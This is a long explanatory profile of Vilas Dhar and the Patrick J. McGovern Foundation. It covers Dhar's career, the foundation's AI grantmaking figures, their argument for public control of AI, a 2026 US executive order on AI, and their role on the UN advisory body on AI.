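# Vilas Dhar as foundation president and AI commentator

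## Dhar's career and the foundation they lead

Vilas Dhar, a computer scientist and lawyer by training, has been president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a Boston philanthropy, since 2020. The foundation held about $1.5 billion at the end of 2024 and spends a little over $70 million a year. Most of that spending now goes to what Dhar calls "AI for public purpose", meaning AI built or funded to meet a social need rather than to earn a profit. Dhar also advises governments and international organisations, and sat on a United Nations advisory body on AI in 2023 and 2024. Their influence rests on the foundation's budget and their access to officials, since they run neither an AI company nor a government agency.

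Most biographies of Dhar come from the foundation or from organisations that Dhar has advised or addressed. Tax filings and older documents are a useful check on these biographies, and differ from them in a few places.

### Engineering, law and a nonprofit incubator

Dhar earned degrees in bioengineering and computer science from the University of Illinois in 2004, according to the Grainger College of Engineering's *Shaping Our Shared Digital Destiny*, and then a law degree from New York University. According to *Vilas Dhar*, an entry in the lawyers' directory Avvo, Dhar was admitted to the Massachusetts bar in 2007 and the New York bar in 2008. They no longer practise law.

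Dhar and their brother Vikas founded Dhar Law, a Boston firm. Harvard Kennedy School's *Digital Innovation Award*, an alumni profile of Dhar, describes it as a "sustainable public interest law firm", and other recent biographies use similar words. Accounts from the time describe a more commercial firm. Washington University's *Attorney Aids Developing Countries* (2012), a profile of Vikas Dhar, gives the firm's primary focus as business law and litigation, and describes additional nonprofit work, much of it unpaid. As part of that work, the brothers led a trip to Haiti to advise on fair elections and planned others to Africa to set up microfinance ventures. *vilas*, a profile written for the software conference DrupalCon in about 2010, describes Vilas Dhar as a partner who handled mergers and early-stage investments, advised startups and chaired the firm's pro bono committee. The evidence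 fits "business firm with a large pro bono practice" better than "public-interest law firm".

The Next Mile Project grew out of Dhar Law, which paid for it. Dhar started the project in 2010 as an incubator for new nonprofits, modeled on those for technology startups. According to *Next Mile Project*, a listing on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist, members got free legal and professional services, some funding, mentoring, shared offices on the Boston waterfront, and a media lab for video and web design. The Social Innovation Forum, a larger Boston nonprofit, took over the project in January 2017 (Social Innovation Forum, 2017). By then, Dhar said, it had helped more than 50 nonprofits in fields such as global health, education and criminal justice.

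Dhar had meanwhile gone back to university, finishing a mid-career master's in public administration at Harvard Kennedy School in 2016 and holding a fellowship on social change there. Before the presidency, Dhar had also begun investing in private companies and managing a portfolio of business and philanthropic investments through a private office, according to *Vilas Dhar*, a biography from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The French-American Foundation's *Vilas Dhar* also mentions a doctoral dissertation in progress at the University of Birmingham, on economic and policy infrastructure for a society that runs on data.

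In a 2026 interview with the Indian newspaper Mint, which the McGovern Foundation republished as *Future of AI is a governance question, not a technology race*, Dhar summarized their career as "having spent 25 years as a computer scientist and building AI". That period would have begun in about 2001, three years before Dhar graduated. Dhar reportedly started out as an AI researcher, but their documented jobs from 2007 to 2020 are in law, nonprofit support, investment and the foundation's board. Biographies also mention an undated residency as a practitioner on AI at the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in Italy. Since 2020 Dhar has directed a staff that builds AI products. The claim fairly describes a long acquaintance with the field, but the record does not show 25 years of hands-on engineering.

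### From trustee to president

Dhar served on the foundation's board before running it. The National Center for Family Philanthropy (NCFP) describes Dhar in its profile *Vilas Dhar* as an independent trustee since the foundation's "inception in 2017" who chaired the audit and investment committees. But the foundation's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *The Patrick J Mcgovern Foundation Inc*, go back to 2002. For most of that time the foundation was close to an empty shell. Its large endowment arrived in 2017, and Dhar first appears as a trustee in the filing for the year to June 2017.

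The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation called Dhar its inaugural president when it announced the appointment in 2020, but it had earlier given the title of president to one of its trustees, Elizabeth S. McGovern. It also employed an executive director, Melinda Cantor, in the two years before Dhar took over. Dhar was the first president of the foundation in its present form, with a professional staff and a mission built around AI.

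Patrick McGovern III, a trustee and the founder's son, praised Dhar's executive experience and said that Dhar shared his father's "passion and optimism about the transformative potential of technology". According to the announcement, Dhar was to build the foundation's own expertise in AI and data science, make it available to grantees, and bring academics, governments and civil society together to design institutions for the new technology. The job calls for an organiser and advocate, and Dhar's background in law and nonprofits suits it at least as well as their engineering degrees do.

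Dhar still holds the post. The profile *Vilas Dhar*, from the nonprofit data.org, lists them as president and trustee. They share control of the endowment with the rest of the board, which in 2024 had four other trustees, including two of the founder's children.

### Where the money came from and what it pays for

Patrick J. McGovern (1937–2014) founded International Data Group (IDG), which published Computerworld, Macworld and PCWorld. He left a fortune in the company, which China Oceanwide, a Chinese conglomerate, bought in March 2017. The foundation had total assets of about $1 million in June 2016. It reported contributions of $1.151 billion over the next twelve months and another $218 million the year after. Its investments have since grown faster than it has spent them, from $1.2 billion when Dhar was appointed to $1.53 billion at the end of 2024.

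Most of the foundation's spending goes to grants, which are typically modest. Grantable's *The Patrick J Mcgovern Foundation Inc*, a summary of the tax data, reports 165 grants in 2024, with an average of $401,000. The foundation funds by invitation only, according to *THE PATRICK J MCGOVERN FOUNDATION INC* in the grants database Impala.

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's 2025 grants, listed in its *As the World Races to Accelerate AI*, illustrate what public-purpose AI means in practice. Jhpiego, a health nonprofit, received $700,000 to extend a tool in Nigeria that scores patients' HIV risk. Open Climate Fix received $900,000 to forecast renewable power for India's electricity grids, and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists received $600,000 to improve software that searches leaked documents. Other grants went to AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and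 practices that determine how AI is built and used. These included $500,000 for a policy laboratory at the Center for Democracy & Technology and $1 million for a UN office to draw up blueprints for national and regional AI centres. The largest single grant, $1.25 million, went to the Aspen Institute for public understanding of AI and debate about policy.

The foundation mostly helps organisations apply AI to a particular problem or argue about the rules for AI. None of the listed grants pays for training a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) or for a large purchase of compute (the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI systems). Grants of this size could not cover either.

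Dhar has added a second activity, building software, which they described to the Chronicle of Philanthropy as "kind of like a tech company wholly owned by a philanthropy". In that interview, *How A.I. Could Solve Humanity's Biggest Problems* (2024), Dhar said the foundation's data scientists and engineers had built a tool that lets newsrooms reuse their old investigative reporting, and were working on another to help funders check the finances of the nonprofits they support. The foundation gives such software away under an open licence. Its technical staff also advise grantees on managing data, testing models and assessing risks.

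The foundation has also advised public bodies on creating regional AI centres, including one in Trinidad and Tobago. It brings other funders together, and more than 150 foundations attended its conference on AI and philanthropy.

### How much of the money is for AI

Descriptions of Dhar's work cite three totals: $411 million since 2017, more than $66 million for AI in a single year, and $500 million overall. Readers can check these against the annual figures. The middle column below gives charitable disbursements, which include the running costs of charitable work as well as grants. In 2024, grants made up $66.2 million of the $73.4 million disbursed.

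| Period | Disbursements in ProPublica's filings | The foundation's announced round |
|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2017 | $217.3 million | |
| Year to June 2018 | $11.0 million | |
| Year to June 2019 | $14.1 million | |
| Year to June 2020 | $28.5 million | |
| July–December 2020 | $20.2 million | |
| 2021 | $43.1 million | |
| 2022 | $73.7 million | |
| 2023 | $73.7 million | $66.4 million, 148 organisations |
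| 2024 | $73.4 million | $73.5 million, 144 organisations |
| 2025 | | $75.8 million, 149 grants |

*McGovern Foundation Awards $66 Million to Advance A.I. for the Public Good* (Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2024) reports the 2023 round, and *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, 2024) reports the 2024 round. When Dhar was appointed, the foundation planned to give $60–65 million a year. It fell short of that in 2021 and has exceeded it every year since.

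The $500 million is a total for all grants, and AI accounts for perhaps half of it. Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs*, a news report on the 2025 round, describes the figure as the foundation's total grantmaking, and the foundation's disbursements are consistent with that. From July 2017 to the end of 2025, the foundation disbursed about $413 million, including running costs. The total reaches $500 million only if it includes the $217 million from the year to June 2017, before Dhar was president and before the foundation had turned to AI.

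Most of that early money probably went to brain research. Impala lists $236 million in grants to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), or 45% of the foundation's recorded giving, and that much would be hard to fit into any other year. McGovern and his wife had promised MIT a very large sum for its McGovern Institute for Brain Research, and in 2020 the foundation said its grants since 2015 had gone to "neuroscience and information technology".

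Some published accounts do not make this distinction. Mint's introduction to its interview, which the trade site Telecom Live reprinted under *Future of AI is a governance question, not a technology race*, describes the foundation as deploying over $500 million "specifically toward AI" under Dhar. The Chronicle's figure of $411 million "for projects related to data science" since 2017 has the same problem, since the foundation disbursed only $264 million between July 2017 and the end of 2023. The foundation's own biography, *About President Vilas S. Dhar*, credits Dhar's leadership with more than $500 million in "commitments", but the foundation disbursed about $360 million from July 2020 to the end of 2025. Promises of future payments might explain some of the difference, but the biography gives no breakdown.

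A safer figure for AI is about $216 million, the sum of the three rounds that the foundation announced as AI funding for 2023 to 2025. This is slightly too high, because the 2024 round includes a few grants with no evident connection to AI, such as $250,000 to Oxfam America for emergency relief in Gaza and the West Bank. Including earlier grants for data science would raise the total.

Dhar told Mint that the foundation is, "I think, the world's largest investor in AI for good". In writing, the foundation claims only to be "among the largest" supporters of public-purpose AI. The weaker claim looks right. Its $75.8 million in 2025 is well above the $18 million in pooled grants from several funders that the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes. But newer donors are catching up. *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that the OpenAI Foundation,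 the nonprofit linked to the maker of ChatGPT, completed a $50 million fund for community organisations and committed another $50 million for 2026. Dhar offered no ranking, and whether any funder is "the largest" also depends on what counts as AI for good.

### Reaching the public

Dhar spends a good deal of time on persuasion as well as grants. They have written opinion essays for TIME, Nature, The Boston Globe and the Indian Express, mostly on who should decide how AI is built and used. They frequently give interviews, such as Politico's *5 Questions for Vilas Dhar*, and have spoken at the World Economic Forum in Davos and the UN General Assembly.

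Dhar's widest audience may be on LinkedIn Learning, a commercial site for professional training, where they teach a course on the ethics of generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other material). The foundation says the course has reached over 500,000 learners and been translated into six languages, but does not say how many learners finished it.

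## Dhar's case for public control of AI

Dhar's case begins with jobs. In a Mint interview republished by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Dhar said people too often ask whether AI will displace humanity. Dhar would rather ask whether people want AI to double output with the same staff or deliver the same output with half the staff. The technology allows either, so the outcome depends on who chooses. Dhar said that "left to markets focused on short-term profit, displacement will dominate."

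Dhar therefore argues that the public should have a say in how companies and governments use AI. He also argues that it should have its own AI capacity, so that people can do more than choose among commercial products.

Dhar offered no evidence for the prediction about markets. A firm whose costs fall may cut prices, sell more and keep its staff, so the effect on jobs depends on demand for its products. Public capacity would also do little to prevent displacement, since a government data centre does not stop a bank from cutting staff. Labour law, taxes and collective bargaining affect layoffs more directly. The case for public capacity is stronger for needs that no company finds profitable to serve, and most of Dhar's examples involve such needs.

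The concern with who chooses also explains why Dhar distinguished "agentic" software from human agency in the Politico interview. Software companies call a program "agentic" if it can carry out a series of tasks on its own. Dhar calls agency "a human virtue", a person's ability to express their interests in the world. An agentic system may complete a task, but it does so without showing compassion or protecting its user's view of a just world. Someone can have capable software and still have no say in how their employer or hospital uses AI on them.

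Dhar also called "agentic AI" a buzzword that overstated what the technology could do. That judgement has held up poorly, since by late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The distinction still applies, because it concerns who holds power rather than how well the software works.

### AI as civic infrastructure

Dhar gave their fullest account of public capacity to Imminent, a publication of the translation company Translated. Dhar said people usually talk about AI as a product, which leaves harms to the courts and inefficiencies to the market. By contrast, people assume that water systems are accountable to the public, that electrical systems meet safety standards, and that communities have a voice in the roads that connect them. Dhar wants AI treated as "civic infrastructure", with the same defaults.

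They acknowledge that governments would need skilled staff to run such systems and that companies would have to accept standards comparable to zoning laws or environmental regulation. Dhar presents the idea as a useful framework that can coexist with other models.

The comparison covers two policies, since private companies supply much of the world's electricity under public regulation, while governments own most roads. Dhar wants some public regulation and some public ownership of AI. In autumn 2025, they said in *The U.N. Talks Artificial Intelligence*, on the New York radio station WNYC, that governments should own compute and data that anyone in their countries could build on. Dhar also wants public money for applications, and careers for AI specialists who would otherwise have to join a technology company to earn a living wage.

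Countries differ in which of these is hardest to supply. Dhar told Mint that in India data is plentiful and large-scale compute is scarce, but the critical shortage is talent, much of which the private sector has absorbed. Dhar still sees India as a model. In Context's *Q&A* (2025), Dhar contrasted the commercial American approach and the government-first Chinese one with India's, in which private companies build products on open-source models. India had already built national identity and payment systems in a similar way. Dhar also cited an open Spanish-language model from Chile's government and its regional partners, which anyone can use for free.

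Current AI, which pools public and philanthropic money for public-interest AI, is the largest fund for such work that Dhar has promoted. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) reported its launch at a summit in Paris. The first $400 million came from the French government, other countries, technology companies including Google and Salesforce, and several philanthropies, including that of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the funders, says in its statement *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI* that Current AI makes grants and that one of its three priorities is access to locally relevant data in fields such as media and healthcare.

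Current AI's founders set a goal of $2.5 billion over five years, and the launch money was 16% of that. Dhar said on the radio several months later that the initiative would "hopefully" gather about $2.5 billion, but gave no newer total. Some of the money comes from companies whose control over AI Dhar wants to reduce.

### Cameras in California and health workers in Rajasthan

Dhar cites California's network of wildfire cameras as one example of useful public AI. The University of California San Diego runs the network, called ALERTCalifornia, with the state fire agency, CAL FIRE. According to ALERTCalifornia, its developers trained a model on a huge archive of camera footage to distinguish smoke from other particles in the air. In a 2023 Reuters report, *California turns to AI to help spot wildfires*, Trotta describes a fire that broke out at 3 a.m. in a remote forest east of San Diego.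 The software alerted a fire captain, who called in about 60 firefighters, and they put the fire out within 45 minutes.

The network now has more than 1,200 cameras and supported the response to about 3,600 wildfire incidents in 2025, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Camera Network Expands Wildfire Detection Across California*. The figures come from an announcement by Axis, a company that works with the programme. "Supported" is a loose word that leaves unclear how many fires the AI found before someone phoned them in, or how much less land burned as a result.

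The funding supports Dhar's view that governments have to pay for this kind of work. By the time the AI trial began, CAL FIRE had spent $20.3 million on the programme over four years, about forty times the foundation's average grant in 2025, and had committed another $3.5 million.

Dhar's other example is Khushi Baby, an Indian nonprofit that supplies software to community health workers in Rajasthan. Its malnutrition model uses data from pregnancy and the newborn period to estimate an infant's risk of moderate or severe acute malnutrition. Health workers receive ranked scores on their phones. The nonprofit trained the model on records of 30,000 people in rural Udaipur, according to its entry at MIT Solve, a programme that supports social ventures. Khushi Baby's *Child Malnutrition* describes the wider system, in which field monitors verify the cases that the software flags.

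The example includes an unverified claim that the model doubled the number of children reached. The model's accuracy figures measure how well it predicts malnutrition, not how many children got help. Khushi Baby keeps careful records of its vaccination work, and reports that over two years its field team in Udaipur closed 579 cases of children who had never received a vaccine. Supporting the claim of doubled reach would require similar counts of malnourished children reached before and after the model was introduced.

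Khushi Baby also has a tie to Dhar's circle, having won the Patrick J. McGovern Prize for AI in Humanity in 2023, according to its *Recognition & Awards*. As in California, though, public money covers much of the cost. Khushi Baby says the governments of Rajasthan and Karnataka pay for servers and health workers' data plans.

### The objection of scale

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). That is about 5,400 times the foundation's $75.8 million in grants that year. If Current AI met its goal, it would have $500 million a year, about one dollar for every 800 the companies spent. Some of the companies' money went on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but the gap would be enormous even if a large share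 of the spending were excluded. The owners of the data centres decide which large models to build and on what terms to sell them, and grants on this scale do not change that.

Dhar has a partial reply. When a radio listener asked about AI's energy use, Dhar told WNYC that the best uses they see in communities are "some of the lowest power implementations". They said most of the power goes to large companies trying to build still more powerful models. The smoke detector and the malnutrition model fit the low-power description, since each does one narrow job that doesn't require a frontier model.

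A tool can need little computing power and still depend on a large company. Microsoft has pledged $5 million to ALERTCalifornia, including a $3 million grant for Azure, its cloud service. Khushi Baby has also built ASHABot, which answers health workers' questions using India's public health manuals. According to Microsoft, it runs on a general-purpose language model like OpenAI's GPT-4. If the supplier raises its price or retires the model, the nonprofit has to adapt. Dhar's reply therefore works for narrow prediction tools, but it works for chatbots only if open public models like Chile's become good enough to replace the commercial ones.

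The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the industry, has a more basic objection. It agrees with Dhar that people need not be passive witnesses to AI, but it recommends organising workers, fighting data centres locally, and pursuing public innovation "without AI at the center". From that point of view, supporting a public AI programme concedes too much, because it means assuming that AI is the right tool. Dhar's examples would answer this objection better if he showed whether spending the same money on more health workers would have helped more children in Rajasthan.

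Dhar recognises that public ownership does not guarantee public control. Dhar told Imminent that governments can use AI to watch their citizens, to sentence defendants who cannot question a human judge, and to score people for food aid or housing with no one accountable for the result. The argument for public control therefore also requires consent.

### The TIME essay on consent

Dhar (2026) opened *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs*, an essay for TIME, with University of Arizona graduates who booed Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, for telling them they would shape AI's future. Dhar thought their anger was justified. Software already ranks pupils, prices loans, sorts patients and screens job applications. Dhar wrote that a person could challenge such a judgment in a courtroom but may have no standing to challenge it when software makes it.

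The essay compares *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of church teaching) that Pope Leo XIV released on May 25, 2026, with President Trump's executive order on AI of June 2. Fortune (2026) likens the encyclical to Leo XIII's 1891 letter on the upheavals of the Industrial Revolution. Dhar took from it the principle that no machine should make lethal or irreversible decisions, a limit Dhar had also proposed on the radio the year before, and a warning that data and algorithms controlled by a few can be used to exclude others. Dhar called the executive order "a strategy for dominance". CSIS's *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, draws a similar contrast, though it credits the administration with moving fast to harmonise regulation.

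Dhar proposed four remedies:

- a public hearing before a body such as a school district buys an algorithm
- notice to people whom an AI system has assessed, and a way for them to appeal
- public review of decisions about frontier models, outside the classified system
- purchasing rules that make public buyers consider who gains from a system, who bears its risks and how people can contest its results

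Only the third responds to the executive order. School boards, cities and states could adopt most of the rest on their own. The first and fourth apply to public buyers, so someone turned down by a private lender or employer would have to rely on the second. Dhar does not explain who would hear those appeals or what a successful one would achieve. He repeatedly says little about enforcement. When a radio listener asked how anyone would enforce AI guidelines against companies that bend the rules, he talked mainly about building public capacity and a more positive idea of regulation.

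### What the executive order provides

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is short enough to compare with Dhar's reading point by point.

| Dhar's reading | The order's text |
|---|---|
| It asks how America stays ahead of China | Mentions "global AI dominance" and "adversaries", but never China |
| Officials will test the most advanced models in secret | Correct, but the classified tests cover only "advanced cyber capabilities" |
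| It settles where officials will decide on the use of frontier AI in war | Contains nothing on weapons or on the use of AI in combat |
| Agencies will determine which models should reach the market | Creates a voluntary framework, and authorises no mandatory licence or preclearance |
| Agencies and companies together choose the "trusted partners" who get early access, and the government may look up to 30 days before them | Correct |
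| It provides no comment period, hearing or enforceable right | Correct, though the clause denying new rights is standard in executive orders |

Dhar describes the procedure well but overstates its reach. His mistake about market release matters most because it affects the remedy. If agencies licensed models, it would be natural to demand a public hearing on each licence, as people do for power stations. But under the order as written, the developer alone decides whether to release a model, so public review would have force only if the government had a stronger role than the one Dhar was criticising.

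Their complaint about access is better founded. The essay cites press reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, spoke with the president before he postponed an earlier draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, also reports that Trump rejected the draft hours before a planned May 21 signing, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns.

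The intervention's effect is less clear. BGR calls the final order a scaled-back version, but Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describe it as nearly identical to a draft that leaked on May 22. The calls may have gained the industry little more than a twelve-day delay. Even so, a few executives could reach the president directly, while the public had no formal way to comment.

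Dhar also objects that participation in the framework "runs by invitation", but the foundation's own grantmaking works the same way. The stakes are lower, since a grant binds only the organisation that accepts it, and Dhar hopes governments will take over the funding. Until they do, a private board chooses which public-purpose AI to support, without a public vote or hearing.

### Secrecy, speed and Dhar's answer

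There is a serious case for a closed process, because tests of a model's cyber capabilities can reveal which attacks it can carry out and which systems remain vulnerable to them. Publishing the results too early would help attackers. The order pairs the tests with a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates the patches. It also lets the government and developers choose partners for early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before a wider release, an advantage they could lose if the details were discussed at a public hearing.

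Foreign competition is another reason for haste. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists protecting American technological advantages from foreign adversaries among the order's aims. A delay that binds only American companies gives their Chinese rivals time to catch up. Creators' syndicated column *Pope Leo Needs Trump to Tame AI* adds the democratic argument that AI moves too fast for a "welter of competing interests and agendas", while a president who has won a national election can act quickly with the authority voters have already given him.

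Dhar answers that a free society "cannot treat speed as a substitute for consent". Dhar argues that contracts, access agreements and default settings accumulate until they are too expensive to undo. This is convincing for schools and welfare offices, since China gains nothing if a school district spends two months on a hearing. A presidential election also gives a rejected loan applicant no way to appeal.

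It is much less convincing for cyber tests, where public review would expose details that need to stay secret. Dhar does not say how to handle this. Officials could publish the criteria for designating a model and release the results once patches are out, while inspectors from outside the agencies, with security clearance, review the rest. That would protect the secrets and still create the "record that someone could be held to" that Dhar asks for.

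### From the order to the auditors

Later in June 2026, soon after the essay appeared, the US government in effect forced Anthropic, the developer of the Mythos and Fable models, to withdraw its most advanced product from the market. In *AI is too important to govern by grudge*, Zakaria writes that the company reportedly had about 90 minutes to comply. He saw the episode as a first battle over whether institutions or "improvisation and raw power" would govern AI.

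The withdrawal supports Dhar's fear of decisions made in private. It does not fit their picture of agencies and companies settling matters together, since the outcome went against a leading developer. Their misreading of the order also looks more prescient, because the text gave agencies no power to decide which models could be sold, yet within weeks the government was in effect deciding it.

On September 29 Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) gives January 31, 2027 as the date for minimum standards on internal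 controls, a month after the auditors are due to be hired.

Outside auditors would partly provide Dhar's third remedy, because someone other than the developer and the security agencies would examine the developer's work. A caller to Dhar's 2025 radio interview had suggested something similar, modelled on Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical devices for fire safety. But the companies will hire the auditors themselves, under voluntary commitments, and the public will learn little unless the auditors publish their findings. Auditing a developer also does not help a student or loan applicant whom an algorithm has misjudged, and most of Dhar's remedies were for people in that position.

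## The United Nations advisory body and other advisory roles

Dhar's best-known official post was on the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), to which UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed them in October 2023. The Advisory Body had 39 members from 33 countries, picked from more than 2,000 nominations. According to the UN, members served in a personal capacity for twelve months, and their job was to recommend ways of governing AI internationally.

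Carme Artigas, a former Spanish state secretary for AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, chaired the group. TIME's *Amandeep Singh Gill* lists Mira Murati of OpenAI, the Chinese policy scholar Zhang Linghan, and Gill, who was Guterres's technology envoy, among the other members. In an interim report published in December 2023, less than two months after it started, the group called for narrowing the gap in AI adoption between the West and the Global South, and for regular scientific assessments like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

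The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on September 19, 2024, after consulting more than 2,000 people. The body began its case for a UN role with the finding that seven countries had joined all seven of the international AI initiatives it examined outside the UN, while 118 had joined none.

### Seven recommendations and their fate

The table gives each recommendation and its status in late 2026. The second column is based on the UN General Assembly resolution that followed, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025, resolution 79/325), the UN's overview of its AI work, and a chronology from UNRIC, a UN information centre.

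| Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|
| A scientific panel should report every year on what AI can do and what risks it brings, with quarterly digests and extra reports on new dangers. | Exists since 2025, with one annual report and optional thematic briefs |
| Governments, companies and civil society should meet twice a year to compare policies and voluntarily share serious AI incidents. | Exists since 2025, but meets once a year for up to two days, with no mention of incidents |
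| A standards exchange should keep a register of definitions and technical standards for evaluating AI. | Not in the resolution; the UN's telecommunications agency has a standards database |
| A network of training centres should offer expertise, compute and data to researchers and officials. | More than 20 countries have joined Guterres's call for a similar network |
| A global fund should pay for compute, data and tools in countries that cannot otherwise get them. | Guterres called for a fund of about $3 billion in February 2026 |
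| A global framework should set common rules for AI training data and encourage data trusts. | Not in the resolution, which lists open data only as a topic for discussion |
| A small AI office in the UN Secretariat should coordinate all of this. | A general office for digital technology, set up in January 2025, does part of the job |

Governments committed to the first two in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted on September 22, 2024, three days after the final report appeared. They had been negotiating it for 18 months, so the report came too late to change much. The group's earlier work had more influence. Anna Karin Eneström, the Swedish ambassador who co-led the negotiations, said the proposal for a panel built "very much" on that work. She was speaking on the day of the report's release, at an event recorded in Carnegie Council's *Unlocking Cooperation*.

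The General Assembly then settled the details of the two bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, in resolution 79/325 on August 26, 2025. It limited them to non-military AI. It gave them no new money from the UN budget and told the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources". The Assembly may decide whether to continue them when it reviews the compact in the session that begins in September 2027.

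Governments accepted a panel and an annual meeting, which cost little, but have not yet paid for the fund. Artigas predicted in September 2024 that the recommendations could be ready for work in under 18 months, and the panel was ready within that time.

### What can be traced to Dhar

The record shows no individual contribution by Dhar to the report. The Advisory Body describes the text as a majority consensus that no member has to endorse in full, and it credits no passage to anyone. In public remarks the week the report was published, Dhar said what they valued in it but did not say what they had contributed.

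At the Carnegie Council event, Dhar argued for the Scientific Panel, saying that most information about AI comes from a few loud voices with commercial motives. Dhar said that, as a computer scientist, they could not name one institution that gave ordinary citizens a comprehensive scientific view of AI. Dhar wanted researchers from many countries on the panel, arguing that the science would be worse without them, and advised the UN to build on existing expert networks.

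Dhar also invited the audience to search public datasets for rare-earth deposits in poor regions, and then for safe surface water in the same places. The first search would turn up detailed maps and the second very little, Dhar said, because people collect data that has commercial value. They wanted governments, companies and philanthropies to pay for data on human needs. Dhar gave no figures, but if data on those needs was never collected, a rule about sharing existing data would not be enough.

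Two days later Dhar spoke at the UN's Summit of the Future, on a panel transcribed in Digital Watch's *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)* (2024). "We too often equate governance with control," Dhar said, and described governance as a way for communities to take part in shared decisions. Applying this to two of the recommendations, Dhar said that the capacity network should begin by asking communities what they want to build, and that the global fund should hold money "apart from and outside of our political mechanisms". Dhar said the group had left the fund's form open so that a participatory process could settle it, but two years later the fund still does not exist.

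Keeping the money outside politics also fits poorly with Dhar's wider case for public control. It would prevent donor governments from using the fund to serve their foreign policy, but it would also make the fund hard for voters to correct.

### A first for the world?

TIME published another essay by Dhar, *The U.N.'s AI Turning Point*, on September 25, 2025, the day Guterres launched the Global Dialogue in New York. Dhar (2025) argued that stories of hype and fear had distorted AI policy and drawn attention away from uses such as detecting wildfires and finding malnourished children. He said governments had trusted markets with social media and put off regulation until the damage was done. He called the new UN bodies "scaffolding" that could keep this from happening again.

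Dhar also claimed that the UN's vote marked "the first time nations have tried to govern AI together". That is wrong, and the Advisory Body's own report lists earlier efforts. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and the G20 both agreed AI principles in 2019. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Governments signed declarations on AI safety at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.

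It was also not the first agreement to include nearly every country. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote and with more than 120 co-sponsors, according to the UN's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. A Chinese-led resolution followed that July. Guterres called the 2024 compact "the first universal agreement on AI governance" in a speech launching the Global Dialogue, on the day Dhar's essay appeared. It would have been accurate to claim, more narrowly, that these are the UN's first standing bodies devoted to AI governance and open to experts or governments from every region.

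Dhar's statement that "193 countries have chosen to act together" needs qualifying too. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, so no country had to declare its support. According to the UN, the United States demanded a vote at the same meeting on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. It could have demanded a vote on the AI resolution as well but let it pass, though it took a different position six months later.

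### Dhar's two tests

The essay set two conditions for the new institutions. The Scientific Panel would lose legitimacy if a few governments and powerful firms dominated it, and AI governance had to include the financing of AI.

Guterres chose 40 panel members from more than 2,600 candidates in an open call. The resolution allowed no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation and excluded UN employees. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. The Assembly approved all 40 for three-year terms on February 12, 2026.

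The panel is geographically diverse. The cap ensures that its members represent at least 20 nationalities and that the United States and China, which dominate AI development, hold at most four seats between them. Members come from all five UN regions. One member is the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, according to UN News' *'The world is looking to you for clarity'*. No company can have more than two employees on the panel. The Advisory Body was closer to the industry, with a Google executive as co-chair.

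The panel's independence from governments is less certain. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said had close ties to Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank. The UN's record of the meeting includes no reply from Russia. One contested member out of 40 does not amount to domination, but limits on nationality cannot establish whether a member is independent of their government. The British delegate asked the panel to publish its rules for using evidence and handling disagreement. This would let outsiders judge the panel's work, which is a better test of its independence than its membership list.

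The second test has gone worse. Dhar wrote that venture capital rewards speed and scale and "cannot carry the responsibility of building equitable systems", and welcomed the UN's early work on voluntary funding for AI in poorer countries. But the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue depend on existing UN budgets and on gifts from states, companies and foundations. The resolution requires donors' contributions to be public, which is a useful safeguard when AI companies may help pay for a body that assesses their products. Dhar also has an interest here, since their foundation's 2025 grants included $1 million to a UN office.

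### The first reports and the first Dialogue

The Scientific Panel published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026. Dickinson summarises its findings for UN News in *AI explained*. The complexity of tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling every few months. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. More than 40 frameworks for governing AI exist, but people rarely test whether they work, and AI companies carry out many of the safety assessments themselves.

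The panel also described an "evidence dilemma". Governments want solid evidence before they regulate, but the technology may have changed by the time they have it. Dhar drew a similar lesson from social media.

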